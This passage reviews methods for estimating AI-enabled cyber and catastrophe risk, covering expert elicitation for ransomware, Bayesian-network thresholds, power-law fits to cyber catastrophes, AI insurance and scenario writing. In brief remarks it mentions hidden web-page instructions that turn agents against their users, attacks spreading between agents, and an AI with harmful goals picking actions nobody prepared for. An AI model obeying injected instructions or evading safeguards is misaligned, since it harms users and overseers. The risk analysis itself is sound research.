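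The researchers' simulation also combines the factors, but it doesn't require every factor to have this shape. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from curves fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplies the values, repeating this process 100,000 times. Using one expert's answers for each whole draw preserves any tendency that expert has to be optimistic or pessimistic about every factor. The published results for this scenario with AI come from the simulated experts.

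| Yearly damage | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the AI of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| With AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The first row barely differs from the rough range without AI. So even if AI had already changed ransomware, the change would be small compared with the uncertainty about ransomware itself. The ratio between the rows is probably more reliable than either row, since an error in the baseline number of groups affects both.

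The percentiles describe uncertainty about average yearly damage, not how much damage varies from year to year. The first row gives a 5 per cent chance that the average exceeds $1.75 billion, which does not mean that damage will exceed this amount in one year out of 20. Setting a risk threshold requires the probability of a loss of a given size, which also depends on how losses from individual attacks are distributed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, which experts find hard to allow for when they estimate an average.

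### Checking the baseline against counts

Ransomware is common enough for some direct checks of the model. The model implies that the ten groups collect about $21 million in ransoms a year. The groups have about 100 members, out of an estimated 3,000 people in the business, so if everyone earned as much per person, ransoms would total roughly $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, put actual ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million. The two totals agree well, but the check does not cover recovery costs, which make up 80 per cent of the modelled damage.

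Counts of successful attacks are less reassuring. Police and industry records that Murray and colleagues collected suggest three or four successes a year per affiliate or convicted criminal. The researchers treated this as a figure per person, which would mean about 35 successes a year for a group of ten, but their own multiplication gives 13. A group with 35 successes would cause about $280 million in damage a year. If the records mostly count whole groups, as some of them may, the damage would be about $28 million. The published estimate lies between the two.

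### How far the experts disagreed

The human experts expected AI to increase the damage much more than the simulated experts did, by over ten times as much in some comparisons. Their estimates of the chances of completing each stage of an attack were similar, differing by 6 per cent on average and never by more than 15. They differed more on quantities that, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit, such as the number of criminal groups, for which the simulated estimates were up to 70 per cent lower.

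The experts' discussion shows why they disagreed. Some thought that AI would let new groups enter the business. Others answered that the main barrier was getting accepted by an established gang, not technical skill, and that one gang had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. They also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at programming would help negotiate a ransom.

An expert who disagrees with everyone else should usually be less certain. The researchers checked whether experts followed this pattern by correlating the width of each expert's ranges with their distance from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts hardly adjusted their confidence. One expert also estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently having overlooked the baseline.

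Because the simulation weights each expert equally, a single extreme answer can dominate the average. If eight experts expect damage of $100 million and a ninth expects $10 billion, the average is $1.2 billion, but the median is still $100 million. The human results were skewed in this way, with a mean above the middle half of the distribution. The simulation cannot show whether the outlying expert is mistaken or has noticed something the others missed, so a regulator would have to decide.

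The simulated experts agreed with one another more, but this is weak evidence that they were right. All five were the same language model, so they probably shared most of their errors. They also sometimes gave lower risk estimates for an AI that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense if it can solve the easier ones too.

Across the nine scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of October 2025 raised expected damage in seven, with the largest relative increase in amateur phishing. In espionage and in ransomware against large companies, expected damage fell. The simulated experts did argue that current AI tools might slow skilled attackers down, but part of the fall comes from the way the method handles ranges. For quantities, the researchers fit a curve whose mean is

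$$\mu = \frac{a+4m+b}{6},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are its lower and upper ends and $m$ is its peak. Suppose that a baseline has a peak of 10 and ends at 1 and 40. Its mean is 13.5. If a simulated expert raises the peak to 12 but gives a narrower range, from 8 to 16, the mean is 12. The expert thinks AI helps attackers, yet the estimated number of attackers goes down. Murray and colleagues noticed that the simulated ranges were often too narrow and symmetric, and they advise against using the exact results for decisions.

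### Bayesian networks and a threshold

A limit on damage can in principle be translated into a requirement for one AI model. Murray and colleagues propose estimating a scenario's share of the total risk, giving it that share of the limit, and calculating how much damage the developer's safeguards must prevent. Suppose a regulator tolerates $500 million a year of additional damage from ransomware, and the scenario above accounts for a tenth of the total risk. Its share of the limit is $50 million. For AI that solves the hardest tasks, the most likely damage is $94 million above the baseline, so safeguards would have to prevent 47 per cent of the increase. If the increase were ten times as large, which is within the simulated range, they would have to prevent 95 per cent.

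Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that many of the companies' capability thresholds for cyberattacks rest on benchmarks alone or on narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence about real attacks. They want quantitative thresholds, so that a developer can tell when it is getting close to one, and they propose Bayesian networks for this purpose.

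A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities directly affect which others. Each node has a table or formula for its probability given the nodes that point to it. When someone learns the value of one node, they can use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the others. The SaferAI models are also Bayesian networks, but they mostly work in one direction, from a benchmark score to an amount of damage. They have too few links to infer, for example, one attack stage's chance of success from the success of another. Jackson and colleagues place more emphasis on combining different kinds of evidence and updating the result as more arrives. They illustrate the approach with phishing and do not propose a specific threshold.

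Here is how updating might work. A developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its model would greatly increase successful phishing, and has promised to add safeguards if the probability passes 50 per cent. Testers then manage to produce convincing campaigns with the model, a result with a probability of 0.9 if the concern is justified and 0.3 if it is not:

$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.3} \approx 0.43.$$

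Next, investigators report a rise in successful phishing, which has a probability of 0.7 if the concern is justified and 0.2 if it is not. This raises the probability that the concern is justified to 72 per cent, and the developer must act. If that probability had started at 5 per cent, the same evidence would have raised it only to 36 per cent. The network makes this dependence on the starting point visible, so outsiders can dispute it, but it cannot supply the right starting point. If the investigators had based their report on the developer's own tests, the network would also wrongly count the same evidence twice, unless someone had drawn an arrow between the two nodes.

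### Dependence and missing routes

Stages of an attack depend on one another because they meet the same defences. Suppose that an attack has three stages and that half of all companies are poorly protected, so that each stage succeeds 90 per cent of the time there and 10 per cent of the time elsewhere. The average for every stage is 50 per cent, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5 per cent. The true rate is

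$$\frac{0.9^3+0.1^3}{2} = 36.5\text{ per cent},$$

because an attacker who gets through the first stage is probably inside a poorly protected company. The correct factors are 50, 82 and 89 per cent. Murray and colleagues do ask for the chance of each stage given success in the one before. Whether experts can make that adjustment in their heads is doubtful, and many of the industry statistics behind the baselines describe companies in general, not those that an attacker has already entered.

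The four main factors also affect one another. More criminals will presumably try an attack that has become easier, but the models do not link the number of groups to the chance of success. If each of these two factors is equally likely to double or to halve, the expected damage is 36 per cent higher when they always move together than when they move independently.

A network can only include the routes that somebody thought of. Statisticians often allow for the others with a "leak" probability $\lambda$. With $K$ independent routes, each with probability $P_k$, the chance that at least one succeeds is

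$$P = 1-(1-\lambda)\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-P_k).$$

Murray and colleagues set the leak term $\lambda$ to zero for simplicity. In the ransomware model, a leak of 5 per cent would raise the chance of success from 6.4 to 11 per cent. Leaving out whole scenarios is a larger problem. The nine models do not cover all cyber risk, and a new kind of attack has a baseline of zero, which stays at zero whatever multiplier the experts choose. Other simplifications push the estimates upwards, because the models assume that attackers get around all of an AI developer's safeguards and that defenders make no new use of AI.

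### From benchmark scores to real attacks

The method needs experts at this step because no data connect benchmark scores to the success of real attacks. Some of the connections are weak. Neither benchmark tests deception, although phishing was the scenario with the largest relative increase. The model bases ransom size on Cybench, partly because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but the researchers say that ransom size is probably not strongly related to either benchmark.

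Even the description of what an AI can do is a rough approximation. The best BountyBench result the researchers had was for an AI that found five of the flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. They added up these ranks, which gave 113, and then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than that. This was the first 14 tasks, whose ranks add up to 105. The simulated experts therefore assumed an AI that could solve the 14 easiest tasks, when the real one had solved two of those and three much harder ones. Randomised trials, in which people attempt attacks on test systems with and without AI, would measure the effect of AI directly, but they are expensive, and nobody can run a realistic one with a national intelligence agency.

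### Baselines that age

The inputs to these models change quickly. In one security company's survey, the average cost of recovering from ransomware fell by 46 per cent between 2024 and 2025. If the model's recovery cost fell by the same percentage, its total would fall by more than a third, even if AI had not changed.

AI changes even faster. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of Cybench tasks, and in 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent of those it attempted. The estimate used an older model's BountyBench score to represent the best AI of October 2025, so it was probably too low when it was published. OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, so the row for AI that solves the hardest tasks is probably the more relevant one now.

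Benchmark scores are easy to update, but the baseline is not, because it is supposed to describe attacks without AI and new incident data increasingly include attacks that use it. Analysts who put the new data into the old model will count AI's effect twice, but if they keep the old data, their picture of criminals, prices and defences will be out of date.

Real attacks can differ greatly from a model's baseline. In a case that Jackson and colleagues recount, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand up to $500,000 from a victim. In the ransomware model's baseline, which excludes AI, a group of ten specialists succeeds about once a month. The comparison is loose, because this criminal did not have to lock any files and investigators publicise the most striking cases. By November 2025, investigators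 had found a state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work of an espionage campaign. The simulated experts had estimated that the AI of October 2025 would reduce the damage in two scenarios, one of which was espionage by such groups.

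## AI catastrophes: insurers' estimates without a loss record

Insurers have no claims from an AI catastrophe, but they have claims from cyber incidents that hit many companies at once. These are the closest available data, because a single fault in widely used software can harm thousands of customers, and so could a fault in a widely used AI model.

### A power law for cyber catastrophes

The researcher Tom Johansmeyer has listed 24 cyber catastrophes over about 30 years, each with economic losses of at least $800 million. Only six happened in the last decade, too few to fit a curve. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, therefore added smaller events of the same kind. They used a language model to group insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 that shared a cause. This produced more than 150 events with at least two victims each, linked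 to over 5,000 claims. A manual check of 600 claims found four mistakes.

Insurance claims leave out part of the economic loss, because an insurer pays nothing below the deductible or above the policy limit. Henderson and colleagues instead measured each event by its number of victims, giving more weight to claims from years with fewer claims. All four catastrophes that Johansmeyer lists for those years were among the ten largest events by this measure. The match is loose, however, because the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 caused the largest loss of the four, $1.7 billion, but ranked third by victims, behind the 2023 data thefts through the file-transfer program MOVEit.

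The fitted power law has a density exponent of 1.74, so the tail exponent is 0.74:

$$P(X > x) \propto x^{-0.74}.$$

An event ten times as large is then $10^{0.74} = 5.5$ times less likely. (One equation in the paper has 1.74 as the exponent, but its result is correct only for 0.74.) The paper's summary gives a range of five to seven times, which corresponds to tail exponents between $\log_{10} 5 = 0.70$ and $\log_{10} 7 = 0.85$.

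To test the fit, Henderson and colleagues generated artificial samples from the fitted power law and measured how far each differed from its own best fit. The difference was larger than for the real data in 52 per cent of the samples. The test rejects a power law only when this share is below 10 per cent, so it did not reject one here. But a lognormal distribution and a power law that bends downwards at large sizes both fitted slightly better on average, and the differences were too small to decide between the three. They kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

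They then refitted the law to 10,000 random resamples of the events and averaged the return periods.

| Size relative to MOVEit | Average return period (years) | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 28 | 40 |
| 100 | 206 | 621 |
| 250 | 474 | 1,904 |
| 1,000 | 906 | 4,486 |

Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times the size of MOVEit would cause a loss of $100 billion to $250 billion. They think insurers could bear this, since five natural disasters in the past 20 years each cost more than $100 billion.

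The average return period of 206 years understates the risk. The standard deviation is three times the average, so a few fits with very long return periods pull the average up. Someone setting a risk threshold also needs the average yearly probability, which is higher than one in 206. For example, if half the fits gave 50 years and half gave 362, the average return period would be 206 years, but the average yearly probability would be 1.1 per cent, or one in 88. The last row of the table can't be right, because when power laws are averaged, the return period must grow at least as fast at larger sizes as at smaller ones. That would put the final figure at about 1,670 years or more.

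The fit predicts one event ten times the size of MOVEit in 28 years, but Johansmeyer's list has nine events since 1998 with losses at least ten times MOVEit's $1 billion. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82 per cent of the listed losses date from 1998 to 2004, and that only one event since 2005 cost ten times as much as CrowdStrike. Their estimate is therefore far too low if the early years of the internet still count as evidence, but reasonable otherwise.

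### An average that depends on the cap

With a tail exponent below 1, the average loss is infinite unless something limits the largest one. Suppose that losses above $x_0$ follow a power law with exponent $\alpha$ and cannot exceed $c$. The average is then

$$E[\min(X,c)] = x_0\left[1+\frac{(c/x_0)^{1-\alpha}-1}{1-\alpha}\right],$$

which grows without limit as $c$ rises if $\alpha$ is less than 1. The table takes events that cause at least $2 billion in losses, assumes one every 4.2 years, and gives the expected loss per year.

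| Largest possible loss | Exponent 0.74 | Exponent 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $4.7 billion | $3.6 billion |
| $2 trillion | $9.7 billion | $6.2 billion |
| $20 trillion | $18.7 billion | $9.9 billion |

Each tenfold increase in the cap nearly doubles the expected loss at the fitted exponent. The claims contain no information about the cap, since the largest event in them is about a hundredth of the lowest cap in the table. An insurer can cap its own loss with a policy limit, which makes its average loss finite, but the victims or the state then bear any loss above the limit.

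Real-world conditions may also cap losses. Henderson and colleagues point out that during the 2017 NotPetya attack, companies that heard about it switched off their computers before it could reach them. The number of victims also cannot exceed the number of organisations.

Even the conclusion that the average loss is infinite assumes that losses are proportional to the number of victims. If losses grow as the number of victims to the power $\gamma$, their tail exponent is $0.74/\gamma$. Under proportionality, $\gamma$ is 1 and the exponent is 0.74. If larger events cost less per victim, so that $\gamma$ is 0.7, the exponent is 1.06 and the average is finite. Studies of data breaches have found that the loss per record falls as breaches get larger, but nobody has measured $\gamma$ for events of this kind.

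### Why AI losses may follow a different curve

AI underwriters have much less usable data than cyber insurers. The MIT AI Incident Tracker contained 1,498 incidents in June 2026 (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*). It rates the severity of ten kinds of harm on ordered scales, not in money. Such ratings can rank incidents but don't show how many times worse one was than another, which underwriters would need to know to estimate a tail exponent.

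*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sets out what insurers would need in order to cover AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act with little human oversight. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains a safety standard for such agents and so has an interest in a larger insurance market. Many disputes over AI end in private settlements, and lawsuits can take years. An agent that fails may also keep producing plausible but wrong results without anyone noticing.

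Claims data also goes out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, if a claim takes a year to reach the insurer's data, agents can by then complete tasks eight times as long as they could when the loss occurred.

AI losses may be becoming less frequent relative to use but more severe. By the company's rough indices, from 2023 to 2025 AI incidents doubled each year while use grew 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent. But the largest disputes grew. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, saying that false AI-generated claims had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and families were suing AI companies over deaths. The indices are noisy and combine very different harms, so they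 are weak evidence of a trend. If the trend is real, however, an average of past claims could fall while the tail gets heavier.

Insurers could base prices on tests of the system instead of past claims. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose pricing each job from the log of what the agent did, the customer's assets and the terms of the policy. In their simulation, this cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per job. But no history of settled claims for AI agents exists yet, so they calculated the "true" losses with their own rules from the same kind of information. If those rules are right, the result shows that a single price for every customer would be badly wrong.

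Trout and colleagues are encouraged by the record of early nuclear insurers, who also had almost no claims. The insurers put the frequency of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, and a later study found this to be the right order of magnitude, unlike the Reactor Safety Study's one in 20,000. The comparison somewhat favors the insurers, because serious incidents include many without a core melt. Nuclear insurers also sent engineers to inspect plants that changed little from year to year, whereas an AI company can replace its model several times during a one-year policy.

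### How a shared cause defeats diversification

An insurer normally reduces its risk by selling many policies, because unusually good and bad results cancel out, but this works only if the losses are largely independent. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80 per cent of deployments, so at least one of them supplies more than a quarter.

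Xu and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a shared cause. Suppose that in any year a common failure happens with probability $q$. Let the average claim per policy be $m_1$ in a year with the failure and $m_0$ in a year without it. As the number of policies $N$ grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

$$q(1-q)(m_1-m_0)^2,$$

which does not depend on $N$. Beyond some point, extra policies no longer reduce the insurer's risk per policy.

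For example, suppose that each customer normally has a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss in a year. There is also a 1 per cent chance that a fault at one model provider causes the same loss for 30 per cent of customers. The average claim is then $12,900 per policy. The table compares its standard deviation with that of independent losses with the same average.

| Policies | Independent losses | With the shared cause |
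|---|---|---|
| 100 | $11,300 | $30,800 |
| 10,000 | $1,130 | $28,900 |
| 1,000,000 | $113 | $28,900 |

Insurance regulators often require insurers to hold enough capital to survive the worst year in 200. With 10,000 policies and independent losses, claims in such a year come to about $158 million. With the shared fault, at a probability of 1 per cent, they come to about $3 billion, or 23 years of expected claims. If the fault's probability were 0.4 per cent, it would occur less than once in 200 years on average, and the calculated figure would drop to about $130 million. An insurer could then satisfy the rule and still be ruined by the fault, just as banks ran short of capital in 2008 because their models neglected joint losses.

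There are reasons to expect less than a total failure. Trout and colleagues note that each provider runs several families of models, that most application developers keep a second provider ready, and that companies patch faults quickly. These precautions help most against an outage. They help less against a weakness that all language models share, such as vulnerability to hidden instructions in a web page that make an agent act against its user, and not at all against a court ruling that makes every company liable for the same behaviour. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that spread from agent to agent, but none had caused a major loss when Trout and colleagues wrote.

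Agents from different companies may also set off failures in one another, as trading programs have done in stock market crashes. Trout and colleagues guess that at most fifty people in the world study such failures full time. An insurer can count how many of its customers use the same provider, but it has no comparable way to measure the risk of these failures.

### Exclusions, pools and the state

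Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from ordinary policies that did not mention AI risk. The industry calls this silent coverage. Insurers had not priced it and often did not know how large this exposure was.

Insurers have begun to remove AI cover from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability insurance. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and other insurers filed their own exclusions, and US regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of such exclusions. Some specialist insurers sell AI cover, but only up to $50 million, and insurers commonly exclude large failures at a model provider.

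That last exclusion is hard to apply. When an agent gives a customer false information, the cause may be the provider's model, the company's instructions to it or a faulty database. Without detailed logs, nobody can tell which it was, and the insurer and the policyholder will argue over whether the policy covers the loss.

Trout and colleagues think private insurers can cover AI catastrophes that cost up to the low tens of billions of dollars. For losses above about $50 billion, they discuss several other arrangements, including a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers and modelled on one that US nuclear operators formed after the Three Mile Island accident. Its members would have a reason to inspect one another, since each would pay for the others' mistakes. But a handful of developers with similar technology cannot spread risk as well as the owners of dozens of separate power plants,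 so most of the mutual's benefit would have to come from preventing accidents.

Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from investors, who earn high interest but lose some or all of their capital if a specified disaster happens. The price could also indicate how likely investors think the disaster is. If they would lose everything in a disaster and demand 4 percentage points of extra interest a year, they presumably put the disaster's yearly probability below about 4 per cent. However, investors know much less about frontier models than the developers do, so the price might mostly reflect that ignorance. Such bonds supply only about 0.5 per cent of cover even in the cyber market.

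The largest losses would fall to governments, as they do under the US law on nuclear accidents. Under that law, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million and the nuclear industry jointly covers about $13 billion more, so a $100 billion accident would leave about $86.5 billion to the government. A government's promise to pay can encourage carelessness, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the US terrorism insurance programme has done so. They suggest that governments ask for security measures and contributions in return.

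These arrangements decide who pays, and most of them still require somebody to estimate the probability of a loss that has never occurred.

### Writing the scenario and pricing it separately

The US Treasury already asks insurers for estimates of this kind. In one exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The scenario specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, and each insurer reports how much it would lose.

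*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agency regularly write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, such as a terrorist using an AI model to design a nerve agent and releasing it on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters would estimate how often each event might happen and how much it would cost. The agency would add their answers to a running estimate and publish it before writing the next scenario. Scenario models of cyberattacks also break an imagined event into parts, but *Dark Speculation* puts more emphasis on finding events nobody has considered.

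Their model sorts catastrophes into three groups: unimagined, imagined but not yet observed, and observed. A new scenario moves an event from the first group to the second, and a disaster moves it to the third. Events in each category of risk $k$ arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda_k$ a year and cause an average loss of $\xi_k$. The estimate of the total yearly loss is

$$\hat L = \sum_{\text{observed}}\hat\lambda_k\hat\xi_k + \sum_{\text{imagined}}\hat\lambda_k\hat\xi_k.$$

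Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who relies on experience and notices only a fraction $\pi_k$ of each imagined risk. That analyst's estimate is too low by

$$\sum_{\text{imagined}}(1-\pi_k)\,\hat\lambda_k\hat\xi_k.$$

Suppose that an observed kind of accident costs $1 billion and happens once in ten years. Underwriters also imagine a $20 billion event that happens once in 100 years and a $300 billion event that happens once in 1,000. The expected loss from all three is $0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6$ billion dollars a year. An analyst who notices only a quarter of the imagined risk estimates $0.225 billion. The analyst also underestimates how much losses vary, with a standard deviation of $4.9 billion a year instead of $9.7 billion. Writing scenarios helps most at the start, and it helps less if other analysts learn to notice the same risks by themselves.

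This improvement follows largely from the assumptions. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters are right on average, and they measure the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true risk. In the example, the analyst's figure for the imagined risks is a quarter of the underwriters', so the analyst would be closer to the truth if the underwriters overestimated those risks by a factor of more than 1.6. Even for ransomware, which has thousands of known victims, experts' estimates of the damage were uncertain by a factor of about 12 in each direction.

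The model also requires a finite average loss, which the cyber data do not support. Its calculations assume that the variance and all higher moments are finite as well, which is not true of any power law. If losses followed a power law, the scenarios would still be useful, but the sum of their expected losses would depend on the largest loss someone chose to include.

Separating the job of writing scenarios from the job of estimating their probability is meant to prevent exaggeration. A writer who has invented a frightening story may come to think it likely, while an underwriter who had no part in it can give it a probability close to zero. Averaging estimates over many rounds also limits exaggeration. If the first estimate is ten times too high, so is the average, but the same error after nine accurate estimates makes the average only 1.9 times too high. A regulator who banned a technology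 because of the first alarming result would therefore be acting when the estimate was least reliable.

The detail that makes a scenario easy to price can mislead people about its probability. If the yearly chance of a radioactive car bomb in any of 50 large cities is one in 1,000, and the cities are equally likely targets, the chance for Atlanta is one in 50,000, and for Atlanta on a particular date it is about one in 18 million. Underwriters have to estimate the whole class of events that the scenario represents, and two underwriters may define that class differently. A detailed scenario also shows where somebody could have stopped the disaster, for example by watching for purchases of certain chemicals, which is useful even if the probability is wrong.

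Carpenter and colleagues list other weaknesses. Their model treats events as independent, but attacks may come in a series after criminals discover a new method, and damage to a power grid can spread to banks and transport. Published scenarios could give ideas to attackers. An AI system with harmful goals might avoid the actions people had prepared for and choose one nobody had imagined. The estimate excludes scenarios nobody has imagined, and analysts who have worked through a long list may wrongly conclude that little risk remains outside it.

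### When the expected loss has no limit

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that a heavy tail can make expected loss unbounded even when it is measured in human welfare. He asked how much people today should give up to provide one extra unit of consumption in the future. Let $C$ be future consumption as a share of today's. With a common assumption about welfare, the answer is

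$$\beta\,E\left[C^{-\eta}\right] = \beta\,E\left[e^{-\eta Y}\right], \qquad Y=\ln C,$$

where $\beta$ discounts the future and $\eta$ says how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If $\eta$ is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people who have a tenth of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people who have a hundredth.

If $Y$ has a Gaussian distribution with a known standard deviation, the expected value of an extra unit is finite. But people have to estimate the standard deviation from a limited record, and allowing for that uncertainty turns the forecast into a Student t distribution. The probability of a collapse then falls as a power of the size of $Y$, while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially, so its expected value is infinite.

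A longer record raises the tail exponent but does not solve the problem. $Y$ doubles from −4.6 to −9.2 between a fall to 1 per cent of today's consumption and a fall to 0.01 per cent. With an exponent of 10, far higher than any in market data, that doubling cuts the probability of a fall at least that deep by a factor of about 1,000. But with $\eta$ at 2, it raises the value of an extra unit of consumption by a factor of 10,000. The next doubling raises that value by a further factor of 100 million.

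Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it would tell society to spend almost everything on preventing a catastrophe, however unlikely.

William Nordhaus, who built one of the main economic models of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman's result holds only under limited conditions. The tail must be heavy enough, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the expected loss is finite and ordinary analysis applies. Nordhaus also doubted that the second condition describes real preferences, because it implies that a society would pay an unlimited amount to remove a minute chance of ruin, while people and governments routinely accept small risks of disaster. He agreed with Weitzman that the choice of distribution matters a great deal.

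Nordhaus's objection removes the infinity, but the answer can still depend on a lower limit on consumption that is hard to justify. Weitzman himself used such a limit to make the result finite. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe, after which every level of consumption from zero to today's is equally likely. With $\eta$ at 2 and no discounting, an extra unit of consumption would be worth 1 if consumption stayed at today's level. If consumption cannot fall below 1 per cent of today's level, the risk of catastrophe adds about 2 to that value. With a limit of 0.1 per cent it adds 20, and with 0.01 per cent it adds 200. The result depends on this limit in the same way that the cyber estimates depend on the largest possible loss.

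Taleb argues that people who face this kind of ignorance can still know what to do, because decision theory is about staying out of trouble and surviving, which does not require a full understanding of the world. His argument supports a strict limit on actions that could end in ruin. It is less useful when every choice carries some risk of ruin, or when people disagree about whether an action carries any.

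### What a survivor's record leaves out

Any human historian would find a record without human extinction, whether the risk had been high or low. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and applying the 3/n rule to that record would give an upper bound of one in 100,000 a year on the risk of extinction from natural causes. But the rule assumes that whoever keeps the record could have observed a failure, and nobody could have recorded human extinction.

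People disagree about whether survival is still evidence of a low risk. If 1,000 civilisations each faced a yearly extinction risk of one in 1,000, and another 1,000 faced a risk of one in 100,000, about 368 of the first group and 990 of the second would remain after 1,000 years, all with the same record of survival. Someone in a randomly chosen surviving civilisation could infer a 73 per cent chance that it belongs to the safer group. Others object that people cannot treat themselves as a random draw, because they could not have found themselves in a civilisation that had died out. On that view, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

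The dispute matters less for AI because the record is so short. Four years without a catastrophe since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only a yearly probability above 53 per cent. That bound assumes the risk stayed the same while the models changed.
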